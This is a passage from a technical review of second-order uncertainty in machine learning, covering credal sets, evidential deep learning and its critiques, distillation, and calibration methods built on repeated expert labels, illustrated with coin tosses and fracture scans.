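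A credal set assigns no weights to its priors. It updates each prior separately and reports the range of results, here a mean between 0.33 and 0.43. Hibshman and Weninger repeat a comparison of a credal set to a committee whose members have different degrees of confidence. A larger set, based on a proposal by the statistician Peter Walley, contains every Beta prior whose two parameters add up to 2. Before any tosses, the probability of heads may be anything between 0 and 1. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, it is between 0.25 and 0.42, and after 300 in 1,000 it is very close to 0.30. This larger set expresses initial ignorance better than belief C does, and still allows learning.

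The set of priors allows learning only because the sum of the two Beta parameters is fixed at 2. If the set contained every Beta prior, some would be so concentrated that even ten million tosses would hardly move them, and the range would stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many tosses were observed. Hibshman and Weninger list this problem, called belief inertia, among the difficulties of credal sets.

Another is dilation, in which new information makes a belief less precise. Suppose we toss a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, and we learn only whether they landed the same way up. Before we learn this, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 0.5. If the coins match, that probability becomes the second coin's unknown probability of heads, so it may be anything from 0 to 1, and the same range applies if they don't match. Since either answer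 makes the belief less precise, someone who knows this in advance might pay not to hear it.

Credal sets also make decisions harder and can require a lot of computation. If the best act changes at p = 1/3, a decision-maker whose range is 0.25 to 0.42 needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. A probability box, or p-box, is a simpler version for numerical outcomes that keeps only an upper and a lower bound on the probability that the outcome falls below each value. Suppose a fracture's healing time is normal, with a mean between 40 and 50 days and a standard deviation between 3 and 5. The probability that it heals within 45 days is then between 5% and 95%. The gap between the bounds represents epistemic uncertainty, and their slope represents chance. The bounds are easy to compute, but they also allow many distributions outside the original set, including ones that aren't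 normal, so later calculations can give wider ranges than necessary.

Manchingal and colleagues report benchmark results that favour set-based methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, these methods recognised unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles and two Bayesian approximations did, and combined high accuracy with good calibration. Several of the winning methods are the group's own. The comparison also involves different training procedures and approximate posteriors, so it can't show that an exact posterior from a reasonable prior would have done worse.

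For many problems, it is enough to repeat the calculation with a few priors that informed people would defend and report all the results. If the means of 0.33 and 0.43 lead to the same decision, the choice of prior doesn't affect it. If they lead to different decisions, the disagreement is worth reporting, and more tosses would help to resolve it.

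## Why training on single labels does not give faithful second-order predictions

Approximating a posterior takes a lot of computation for a large network, and an ensemble requires training several networks. Evidential methods try to avoid both by training one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution, using a loss on ordinary labels. Proper scoring rules make it possible to learn first-order predictions from such labels, so it was natural to hope that some loss would do the same for second-order predictions.

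### Networks that output a distribution

For the X-ray scans, an ordinary classifier outputs one number, the probability that a cast is needed. An evidential network outputs two, the parameters a and b of a Beta distribution, or one Dirichlet parameter per label when there are more than two. An output of 8 and 4 means a 67% chance that a cast is needed, as firm as if the network had started from belief C and seen ten labels for that scan. A single run of the network produces both the probability and the claim about its firmness.

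Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir gave the approach its name in 2018. With two labels, their loss for a reported distribution R and a label y (1 or 0) is essentially

E[(p − y)²] + λ × KL(R, uniform),

where E averages over the values of p in R, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ is a number that the user chooses. The first term rewards reports that fit the label. The second is a penalty for moving away from belief C.

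Other groups used variants of this method. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales added examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data and trained the network to output a flat distribution for them. Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, use log-loss instead of squared error. They also estimate how densely the training examples lie around an input and convert that density into pseudocounts, so that the network should return the prior for an input far from all the examples. In the same year, Alexander Amini and colleagues extended the approach to regression. Their network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

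Evidential methods became popular because they were fast and did well at recognising inputs unlike the training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when the methods succeed at such tasks, they succeed despite measuring uncertainty poorly. The methods are now mainly of interest as fast detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and for showing what a network can learn from a label.

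### A label tests only the mean of a belief

Suppose a forecaster holds a belief about p and reports a distribution R, which may or may not be that belief. Let L(R, y) be any loss that compares the report with one label. If the forecaster knew p, the expected loss of the report would be

p × L(R, 1) + (1 − p) × L(R, 0).

This is a straight line in p, like the expected loss of the doctor who has to decide about a cast. Its average over the forecaster's belief is therefore its height at the mean, p̄:

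p̄ × L(R, 1) + (1 − p̄) × L(R, 0).

Beliefs A, B and C all have a mean of 0.5, so under each of them a report R has an expected loss of ½L(R, 1) + ½L(R, 0). The report that is best under A is therefore also best under B and C. A strictly proper second-order loss would have to make A the only best report for someone who holds A, and B the only best report for someone who holds B, which no loss can do. L can be any function of the report and the label, so adding a penalty for overconfidence doesn't help.

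Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) developed this into a general theory of second-order scoring rules for classification and regression. They conclude that no loss seems to make a learner report its second-order beliefs faithfully, as strictly proper rules do for its probabilities. They argue that this is because the loss compares a distribution over probabilities directly with a label, skipping the probabilities in between.

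One of their theorems is too strong, at least in the January 2023 version. According to the theorem, a nearly continuous loss can't be proper, let alone strictly proper, if it is lower whenever the report gives a higher mean probability to the observed label. The Brier score of the report's mean, (p̄ − y)², is a counterexample. It meets these conditions, and it is proper because a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting a distribution with the right mean. The proof requires a belief whose mean is positive and smaller than a certain bound, but for this score the bound is half the mean itself, so no such belief exists. This doesn't affect the argument above, which rules out only strict propriety.

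A loss that is proper but not strictly proper doesn't help much here, because every report with the right mean ties for the best score. Some evidential methods still use such a loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) call this the inner version in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, because the method averages over p and then calculates the loss of that average. They prove that for Dirichlet distributions, and for those used in Amini's method, different second-order reports can have exactly the same loss on every possible label.

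In regression, the same predictive distribution can be split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Suppose a network predicts how many days a fracture will take to heal, and one of its four outputs, α, is 2. The aleatoric variance is then β and the epistemic variance is β/ν, where β and ν are two of the other outputs. If β is 14 and ν is 0.5, the aleatoric variance is 14 and the epistemic variance is 28. If β is 28 and ν is 2, these values are swapped. With the fourth output unchanged, both settings give the same predictive distribution, with a total variance of 42, so comparing the predictions with observed healing times cannot favour one split over the other, however many observations there are.

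Amini's loss includes a penalty, proportional to α + 2ν and to the size of the prediction error, which is supposed to prevent overconfidence. The penalty breaks the tie between settings with the same predictive distribution, but it is always lowest for the smallest ν, whatever the data. Since the epistemic share of the variance is 1/(1 + ν), the loss is lower when more of the variance is labelled epistemic, even if the network has seen millions of fractures.

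### Averaging the loss rewards false certainty

Most evidential classifiers use the outer version, which calculates the loss for each value of p and then averages the results. This loss distinguishes between reports with the same mean, but it is lowest for the one that expresses the most certainty.

In their 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues state two requirements for a second-order loss. They apply them to repeated tosses of one coin, where all the labels are about the same p:

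1. The uncertainty of the report that minimises the loss should, on average, never rise as the number of tosses grows, and should fall at some point.
2. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the report should converge to certainty about the true p.

These two conditions require only that the learner learns, without fixing how uncertain it should be after ten tosses. An exact Bayesian with a uniform prior meets both.

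Without a penalty, the outer loss fails the first requirement because of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For the squared error, the gap is exactly the variance of the report:

E[(p − y)²] = (p̄ − y)² + Var(p).

Reporting belief A gives a loss of 0.25 whichever label appears, while reporting C gives 1/3 and reporting B gives 1/2. The loss penalizes doubt about p and never rewards it, so the best report for any belief puts all the weight on that belief's mean. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, the report with the lowest loss is certainty that p = 0.3, and the best report after a single toss would be just as certain. Log-loss has the same effect because it is also convex.

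Bengs and colleagues describe the loss as suited to a learner that draws a value of p at random from its belief and uses it as its prediction. Such a learner would do better to predict the mean every time. They also consider concave losses, which are rarer, and find that these lead to certainty about an extreme value of p. After 3 heads and 7 tails, the learner would be certain that p is 0, which is impossible given the three heads.

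Jürgens and colleagues extend the result from coins to networks flexible enough to represent any relation between inputs and probabilities. If the loss is convex, reporting certainty for every training example is one way to minimise it.

### What the penalty does instead of a prior

The penalty is meant to counteract this pull towards certainty. The coin shows exactly how far it succeeds. Take log-loss and a uniform prior, and suppose that a share h of the tosses have landed heads. If the penalty applies to each label, the average loss per toss is

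E[−h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)] + λ × KL(R, uniform).

The distribution that minimises it has a density proportional to p^(h/λ) × (1 − p)^((1−h)/λ), which is

Beta(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ).

The two parameters depend only on the share of heads and λ, and they add up to 2 + 1/λ after any number of tosses. By choosing λ, the user in effect makes the learner behave as if it had been trained on 1/λ labels.

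Now suppose that the penalty applies once to the whole data set, and that the losses for the n tosses are added up instead of averaged. The minimiser becomes

Beta(1 + nh/λ, 1 + n(1 − h)/λ),

and with λ = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. The table shows the reported distribution under both arrangements, with its mean and standard deviation.

| Penalty | After 3 heads in 10 tosses | After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses |
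|---|---|---|
| On each label, λ = 1 | Beta(1.3, 1.7): 0.43, 0.25 | the same |
| On each label, λ = 0.1 | Beta(4, 8): 0.33, 0.13 | the same |
| On each label, λ = 0.01 | Beta(31, 71): 0.30, 0.05 | the same |
| Once for all the data, λ = 1 | Beta(4, 8): 0.33, 0.13 | Beta(301, 701): 0.30, 0.014 |

When the penalty applies to each label, λ = 0.1 gives the right second-order prediction for ten tosses and the wrong one for any other number. At λ = 1, even the first-order prediction is wrong. It is 43% for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and more tosses do not correct it.

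The last row shows that optimisation itself isn't the obstacle. Bengs and colleagues cite a general result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) that a Bayesian posterior minimises a loss with two terms, one for fit to the data and one for distance from the prior. Variational inference relies on the same fact. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to the last row because that row's loss compares the report with all the tosses at once, and because the prior supplies what the labels can't. Evidential methods use nearly the same formula, but they apply the prior again for every example, so the data never outweigh it.

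Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to missing information. A flat report is right at the start and wrong after a thousand tosses, but the loss depends only on the report and one label, not on how many tosses the learner has seen. They suggest that λ could shrink as the data grow, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. This objection seems too harsh for the coin, since setting λ to 1/n gives exactly the posterior and requires only counting the tosses.

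A single λ cannot suit every input when a network has more relevant labels for some inputs than for others. Suppose a clinic trains a network on 990 scans of wrists and 10 of ankles, and the network can treat the two groups separately. With λ = 1/1,000, it will report both probabilities as confidently as if it had seen 1,000 labels for each group, although it has seen only 10 for ankles. With λ = 1/10, its uncertainty will be right for ankles but far too high for wrists. The right λ depends on how many labels are relevant to each input, and finding that number from the data requires assumptions about which inputs are alike. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior over functions encodes those assumptions.

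### Theorems about λ, and a simulation that doesn't test them

Bengs and colleagues state two theorems about the penalty on each label. The first is that the report never converges to certainty if λ is too large, and the second is that it is certain from the start if λ is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs use 0 for the differential entropy of complete certainty, when the correct value is minus infinity. With the correct value, complete certainty has an infinite penalty for any positive λ, so the second theorem fails. The first becomes stronger, because no positive λ allows convergence. The Beta formula is consistent with this, since it gives a distribution with some spread for every λ above 0.

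Shen and colleagues don't say whether a small λ could satisfy the first requirement. For log-loss and a fair coin, the formula shows that it can't. With λ = 0.1, the report after one toss is Beta(11, 1) or Beta(1, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.08. After very many tosses it is close to Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14. The learner reports more uncertainty after more tosses because small samples tend to have unequal shares of heads and tails, and the formula uses those shares without adjusting for sample size. So the 2022 paper's overall conclusion, that these losses don't make a learner report its uncertainty faithfully, still holds despite the faulty proofs.

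The paper's simulation is harder to interpret. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and a coin with a 5% chance of heads, in samples of 10 to 100,000 tosses. They then searched mixtures of two Beta distributions for the report with the lowest loss, using the Brier score. They measured a report's spread by its entropy over 1,000 bins between 0 and 1, which is about 9.97 bits for the uniform distribution and 0 if all the weight is in one bin. For the fair coin with λ = 1, the average entropy fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000.

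A penalty on each label would not produce such a fall. Under the Brier score, the best report would have the same width for any number of tosses. With λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, its entropy would be about 9.7 bits in any large sample, but the reported values are 6.5 bits after 100 tosses and 1.6 after 100,000. For λ of 0.1 or more, most of the reported entropies depend only on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, the fair coin has an entropy of 4.870 bits with λ = 10 and 100,000 tosses, and 4.869 bits with λ = 0.1 and 1,000 tosses. That pattern is what one would expect from a single penalty on the whole data set, so this is probably what the simulation used. (One value that doesn't fit is the entropy of 0 for λ = 0.00001 after ten tosses, where a single penalty should leave about 1.5 bits.)

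If so, the simulation shows a learner whose uncertainty shrinks with data, at a rate set by λ. It therefore doesn't support the claim that uncertainty persists however much data there is, which has to rest on the mathematics. The simulation does show that adding a penalty to a Brier score doesn't reproduce Bayesian uncertainty, even with only one penalty for all the data. In large samples, the reports were about equally wide for the two coins, whereas the exact posterior would be less than half as wide for the 5% coin as for the fair one.

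### Evidential networks in practice

Real networks may behave differently from the coin example, since training seldom reaches the exact minimum of a loss. To test this, Jürgens and colleagues compared the networks' second-order predictions with a reference distribution. This is the distribution of first-order predictions one would get by collecting many new data sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. For ten tosses of a coin with p = 0.3, it has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.145.

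One experiment trained small networks on samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 labels. Each example had one input x between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The reference distribution was estimated by drawing 100 new samples of each size. Evidential networks trained with the outer loss and no penalty gave predictions with almost complete certainty. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened their intervals, but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. For all six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5, the predictions remained relatively far from the reference.

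In longer training runs with the outer loss and no penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the best value is infinite. With the inner loss, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights ended up with very different parameters, because the loss does not determine a unique best set. The penalty reduced both problems, so Jürgens and colleagues see it mainly as a way to stabilise training. In their analysis, it fixes an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole, whose size depends on λ rather than on what the network has learned.

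One weakness of the comparison by Jürgens and colleagues is that even a perfect Bayesian would not match the reference. If a fair coin lands heads 3 times in 10, the reference is centred on 0.5, while the posterior from a uniform prior is centred on 0.33. The experiment includes no Bayesian method or ensemble, so it is hard to judge how large a distance from the reference should count as a failure. Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference isn't a ground truth. Their theorem about the penalty shows only that some value of λ gives the wrong distribution for some input.

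Shen and colleagues have a sharper theorem and a test that needs no reference. They show that several losses with different motivations, including those of Posterior Networks and of one version of Malinin and Gales's method, are equivalent apart from details such as the use of unfamiliar examples. For any input, these losses train the network towards the same kind of target. The target's parameters are the prior's parameters plus the true probabilities divided by λ, with no term for the number of training examples. This is the coin formula with true probabilities in place of the share of heads, and it holds for any number of possible labels.

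Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, but this theorem implies that an evidential network's estimate of it should not. Shen and colleagues tested this by training evidential networks on image data sets of different sizes and using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty on test images. Accuracy rose with more data, while the mutual information hardly changed.

The aleatoric score is also unreliable. It should depend only on the true probabilities, but it changed with λ in the experiments. For a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit, the target distribution has an aleatoric score of 0.80 bits with λ = 1, 0.94 with λ = 0.1 and 0.99 with λ = 0.01. The epistemic score is the rest of the 1 bit. So the user sets the split between the two scores by choosing λ before training.

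### Ranking inputs without measuring ignorance

Evidential scores can still be useful for picking out unfamiliar inputs, which only requires that those inputs score higher than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the good results in the literature. They suggest that the scores may roughly measure how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

Shen and colleagues argue more specifically that the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to write down a detector of unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, the loss drives the sum of the Dirichlet parameters towards a large value of about 1/λ. On unfamiliar inputs the sum is often smaller, and some methods train it to be. Energy-based detection, an existing technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs, does nearly the same thing with the outputs of an ordinary classifier and is not presented as a way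 to express second-order beliefs.

Their experiments fit that account. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and tested whether the epistemic score could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images in four other datasets. Smaller values of λ always did better. At λ = 0.0001, training pushes the network toward about 10,000 pseudocounts on every familiar image, however many images it has seen. The best setting for detection would therefore also be the most misleading if its pseudocounts were read as a measure of confidence.

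A ranking that works for detection may also fail for other purposes. The clinic with 990 wrists and 10 ankles would like to know that more ankle scans are worth collecting. At the minimum of the loss, both groups have the same number of pseudocounts, so the score doesn't show which group has less data. In practice, training may stop before that minimum, and the scores may then contain some of this information by accident. Posterior Networks are designed to provide it through their density estimates, but Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for them on real images, and report that the density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

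### Repairs

Shen and colleagues recommend restoring the uncertainty about the model that evidential methods left out. Their Bootstrap-Distill method trains several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data and records the probabilities they predict for each input. It then trains a single evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits those probabilities. Earlier methods had already applied this last step, called distillation, to ensembles and to dropout.

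Distillation avoids the impossibility argument because the evidential network learns its second-order distribution from several values of p for each scan, one from each ordinary network, rather than from labels. The loss rewards a report close to belief B if half of the networks predict 1% and half predict 99%, and a report close to belief A if they all predict 50%. Shen and colleagues present this as a limit on the 2023 paper's negative result. The two are compatible because Bengs and colleagues considered only losses that compare a report with labels.

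In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred kinds of object), distillation from ensembles and Bootstrap-Distill detected unfamiliar images and flagged likely mistakes better than the older evidential methods, most clearly on CIFAR-100. The epistemic score from Bootstrap-Distill also fell as the training set grew, unlike the older methods' scores.

Distillation requires training all the ordinary networks first, so it saves computation only when the finished model makes predictions. The evidential network also inherits its teachers' flaws. If they are all built on the same mistaken assumption, it will learn to be confident too. Its output faithfully represents the spread of the teachers' predictions, but as with any ensemble, that spread may not be a reasonable belief.

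Work on penalties has continued alongside distillation. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) revisits regularised evidential models and cites the critiques by Bengs and colleagues (2022), Jürgens's group and Shen's group. A better penalty may well make training more stable or improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. But if the loss still scores each report against one label, the expected loss depends on the belief only through its mean, so no penalty can make the loss strictly proper.

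More informative labels would remove that restriction. The chance that two doctors agree about the same scan differs under beliefs A, B and C, so a loss on pairs of labels can distinguish them.

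## Learning from several labels for the same input

Suppose two doctors look at the same scan without consulting each other, and each calls for a cast with probability p. If we knew p, the chance that both call for one would be p². Since we don't, we average p² over a belief about p, which gives 1/4 under belief A, 1/2 under B and 1/3 under C. The table shows all the outcomes and the covariance of the two labels when "cast needed" counts as 1 and "no cast" as 0.

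| Belief | Both "cast needed" | Doctors disagree | Both "no cast" | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The covariance is the chance that both labels are 1, minus the product of their separate chances:

E[p²] − p̄² = Var(p).

This is the epistemic score of the variance split. The aleatoric score, E[p(1 − p)], is half the chance that the doctors disagree. We can therefore estimate both scores by counting.

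An ordinary loss can now reward the right report. Suppose a model predicts a probability for each of the four possible pairs of labels and is scored with log-loss. Under belief B, the expected loss is 1 bit for reporting B's probabilities and 2 bits for reporting A's. Under belief A, it is 2 bits for reporting A's probabilities and infinite for reporting B's, because B gives zero probability to the two labels disagreeing. The expected loss of a report now depends on p² as well as p, so the spread of the belief matters as well as its mean.

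We can learn little about one scan from two labels, so we need many scans. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 scans a probability of 50%. With one label per scan, we can't tell whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut. When two doctors label each scan, they disagree on roughly 500 scans if all are ambiguous and on about none if all are clear-cut.

### Letting a model see another answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method. It compares the model to a student, who benefits from copying only if they don't know the answer. The model first predicts one expert's answer. It then sees that answer and predicts a second expert's answer to the same input. Training minimises the sum of the two log-losses.

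After training, the model needs no more expert answers. It assigns some probability P(y) to an answer y. It then receives y as if an expert had given it, and assigns a probability P(y | y) to the next expert repeating it. The epistemic variance is

P(y) × (P(y | y) − P(y)).

For "cast needed", P(y) is 0.5 under all three beliefs, while P(y | y) is 0.5 under A, 1 under B and 2/3 under C. The formula therefore gives 0, 1/4 and 1/12, as in the table.

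Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, over each group of inputs it treats alike, its predicted probabilities match the average of the true probabilities, and its reported variances and covariances match those of the true probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. Developers can therefore improve second-order calibration by applying methods that improve ordinary calibration to pairs.

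The variance from a calibrated pair model gives a bound on its errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, among inputs with predicted variance V, at most a share β have a true probability more than √(V/β) away from the prediction. For example, among scans with a prediction of 50% and V = 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. The bound holds for any distribution of p, so it is often loose. For belief C, the range is wider than the whole interval from 0 to 1.

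Johnson and colleagues also bound the share of answers that no expert would give, which they call statistical hallucinations. This share is at most 1 − P(y) / P(y | y). Under belief B, the bound for "cast needed" is 50%, which equals the true share because half the scans clearly need no cast. Under C, the bound is 25%, but the true share is 0 because C gives no weight to p being exactly 0.

Both bounds assume calibration on pairs, which real models only approximate. For yes-or-no labels, Johnson and colleagues also show how to measure a model's errors without that assumption, using separate scans with two labels each. If q is the model's prediction for a scan, they calculate

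(y₁ − q) × (y₂ − q).

The two labels are independent for a given scan, so this product averages (p − q)². With a single label, (y − q)² averages (p − q)² + p(1 − p), which mixes the model's error with the randomness of the label. For an ensemble whose members all predict 99% when the truth is 50%, the product averages 0.24 over many such scans. Pairs of labels can therefore be used to detect an error shared by all members, which can't be detected by splitting the ensemble's own predictions.

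Johnson and colleagues use these products to build intervals for p that require no assumptions about how p depends on the input. Rina Barber proved in 2020 that if each input has only one label, intervals of this kind must usually contain the label, 0 or 1, and so are often too wide to be useful. With a second label, this restriction no longer applies, but the intervals may still need a lot of data, and the main illustration uses a million pairs.

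### How well pair models know their errors

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images from ten classes, such as trucks and deer, with labels from at least 50 people per image. Johnson and colleagues treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They trained pair models and several alternatives on the same labels, then compared each model's estimate of epistemic variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes. They also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image.

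| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair model, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair model, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's reported variance was the same on both versions, although its error nearly tripled. The better pair model's variance was about right on both, and the model named the object in the original version as accurately as the ensemble did. Errors can cancel out in an average, so Johnson and colleagues also compared variance and error within 100 groups of predictions. On the original version, the typical gap was 0.009 for the better pair model and 0.039 for the ensemble.

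The method can also handle answers that are whole sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about digits of π, in which early digits came up more often. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. Given the statement "That's the number six" about this digit, the model became much more likely to repeat it, with a ratio P(y) / P(y | y) of 0.29. For "That's an even number", which is easier to get right by luck, the ratio was 0.53. For the 236th digit, which the model had learned, true statements had ratios close to 1. Keeping only statements with ratios near 1 left a share of false statements similar to or smaller than that left by filtering by likelihood or by agreement among several samples. However, some malformed statements had ratios in the thousands, which would be impossible for a calibrated model.

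In another test, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which part of the ice was unsafe, but the model was shown this only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the same unsafe patch, so when the patch was hidden, one expert's route helped predict the other's. A filter on the ratio then rejected paths across the lake and kept those that went around it.

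### Snapshots of more than two labels

Pairs of labels determine the mean and variance of p but not the rest of its distribution. For example, belief C has the same pair probabilities as a belief split evenly between p = 0.21 and p = 0.79. Three labels can't separate these beliefs either, because both are symmetric around 0.5. Four labels can, but the probabilities differ only slightly. The chance that all four are positive is 20% under C and 19.4% under the other belief.

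Ahdritz and colleagues generalise from pairs to k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent labels for one input. They call a model higher-order calibrated if each second-order prediction matches the spread of true probabilities over all the inputs that receive it. Nobody can observe those probabilities, so they also define kth-order calibration, which requires only that the predicted distribution of k-snapshots match the observed one. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and the pair method corresponds to k = 2.

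For yes-or-no labels, a model with kth-order calibration gives the first k moments of the distribution of p, the true probability of a yes. These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Knowing more of them allows tighter statements about p. Suppose the true probabilities in a group are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The mean and variance alone guarantee that at least 95% of them lie between 0.24 and 0.76. Adding the fourth moment narrows this range to between 0.36 and 0.64.

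As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches higher-order calibration. If a model's snapshot predictions are off by at most ε, its second-order predictions are off by at most

ε + (number of possible labels) / (2√k).

The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, with the changes in probability summed over all labels. Halving the second term takes four times as many labels per input. With two possible labels and k = 100, the term is 0.1, which corresponds to an average shift of 0.05 in p. With ten possible labels and k = 50, it is about 0.7, so the bound is not very informative for CIFAR-10H.

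If a model is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric score for an input equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of all inputs with the same prediction, whether measured by entropy, variance or any other concave function of the probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues also prove the converse, that all of these scores are right only if the model is higher-order calibrated. Pairs of labels are enough for the variance split, but entropy needs longer snapshots. For example, C and the belief at 0.21 and 0.79 give the same probabilities for pairs of labels, but their aleatoric entropies are 0.72 and 0.74 bits.

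One of two ways to reach kth-order calibration is to train a model to predict snapshots of k labels directly, treating each possible set of label counts as a class. If there are two possible labels, this requires only k + 1 classes, but with ten possible labels it requires 55 classes for snapshots of two and 92,378 for snapshots of ten, so the output layer quickly becomes too large as k grows.

Alternatively, the developer can leave an ordinary trained model unchanged and correct its output afterwards. The developer groups the inputs that the model treats alike, collects one snapshot for each input in a sample from the group, and uses the observed label shares as the second-order prediction. If ten doctors label each of 200 scans that the model puts at 50%, the prediction becomes a list of 200 equally weighted shares, such as 0.4 or 0.9. For ten-label snapshots with two possible labels, the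 theory calls for about 2,100 scans per group to get within 0.1 of the true snapshot distribution with 95% confidence.

### The CIFAR-10H experiment with longer snapshots

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the correction by training a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with one label. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by the network's most likely class and the probability it assigned to that class. They used half of the images to supply snapshots for the correction and the other half to test it. The error is the gap between the predicted aleatoric entropy and the average entropy of the annotators' labels in the same group.

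The last column below adds a calculation for a scan on which doctors are evenly split. It shows the average aleatoric score we would get if we treated the shares in each snapshot as true probabilities. The correct score is 1 bit.

| Labels per snapshot | Error on CIFAR-10H | Score for an evenly split scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.50 bits |
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.83 bits |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.92 bits |
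| 50 | 0.026 | 0.99 bits |

With one label per scan, every share is 0 or 1, so every group looks clear-cut. Snapshots with more labels gradually correct this, which probably explains much of the improvement on CIFAR-10H. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 without any repeated labels, so correcting with pairs was no better than using the ensemble. That result reflects this way of calculating entropy more than it reflects a limit of pairs, since the covariance of two labels estimates the variance split without such a bias.

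The error at 50 labels is also very low because the "true" probabilities in this experiment are shares of 50 or so annotations, which makes them about as coarse as the snapshots. The error for single labels is harder to explain. If every predicted aleatoric score is 0, the error should equal the average entropy of the annotations, which Ahdritz and colleagues put at 0.17 rather than 0.50. The corresponding figures match on FER+, a set of about 36,000 pictures of faces with ten labels each. The downward trend on CIFAR-10H is therefore easier to trust than the exact values.

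On FER+, correcting a finished model worked better than training directly on snapshots. With four labels per face, the error was 0.139 for the correction and 0.355 for direct training, although the two methods may have grouped the faces differently. On CIFAR-10H, the images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or cropped closely. People found these images easy, so the network could still learn to classify them better. The most aleatoric images were mainly of poor quality, and the annotators disagreed about them.

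### Correcting a reported variance

Groups are crude because the developer has to choose their boundaries. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, avoid them for yes-or-no labels. They start with any model that outputs a mean and an epistemic variance, such as an ensemble, and add a little random noise to both numbers. They then fit two smooth functions of the noisy numbers, one to the first label, y₁, and the other to the product of both labels, y₁y₂. The first function estimates the average of p, and the second estimates the average of p².

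Suppose an ensemble's predictions for some scans have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02. If the curves give a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.4, the corrected variance is 0.4 − 0.5² = 0.15, so the ensemble was far too confident that the scans were ambiguous.

Two scans may never receive exactly the same pair of numbers, so no amount of data guarantees a good estimate without some smoothness, which the noise provides. With n pairs, the error in estimating the noisy model's calibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The guarantee covers the noisy model, not the original, and its constants are large. At the smaller of their noise levels, the theory requires polynomials of degree about 1,760 with 50,000 pairs, whereas the experiments capped the degree at 88 and used a simpler fitting method.

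In simulations, the simpler version worked well. Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained an ensemble of 20 networks. The ensemble's reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance of p. Correcting it with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

They also used real votes from crowd workers on 300 questions about weather sentiment. The task was to find questions on which two new workers would disagree. The full correction found 46.4 disagreements per 100 questions checked, compared with 30.9 when they corrected only the mean and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. However, they constructed the model's scores so that the variance mattered and neither score was informative by itself. The test therefore shows that the correction can use this information when it is present, but not how often real models provide it.

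### What single labels can still check

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per input. Among all inputs that receive the same second-order prediction, the share of positive labels must equal the mean of that prediction. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model assigns belief A to 100 scans and belief B to another 100, and both beliefs have a mean of 50%. If 30 patients in one group and 70 in the other need casts, the model is calibrated at 50% overall but fails the test.

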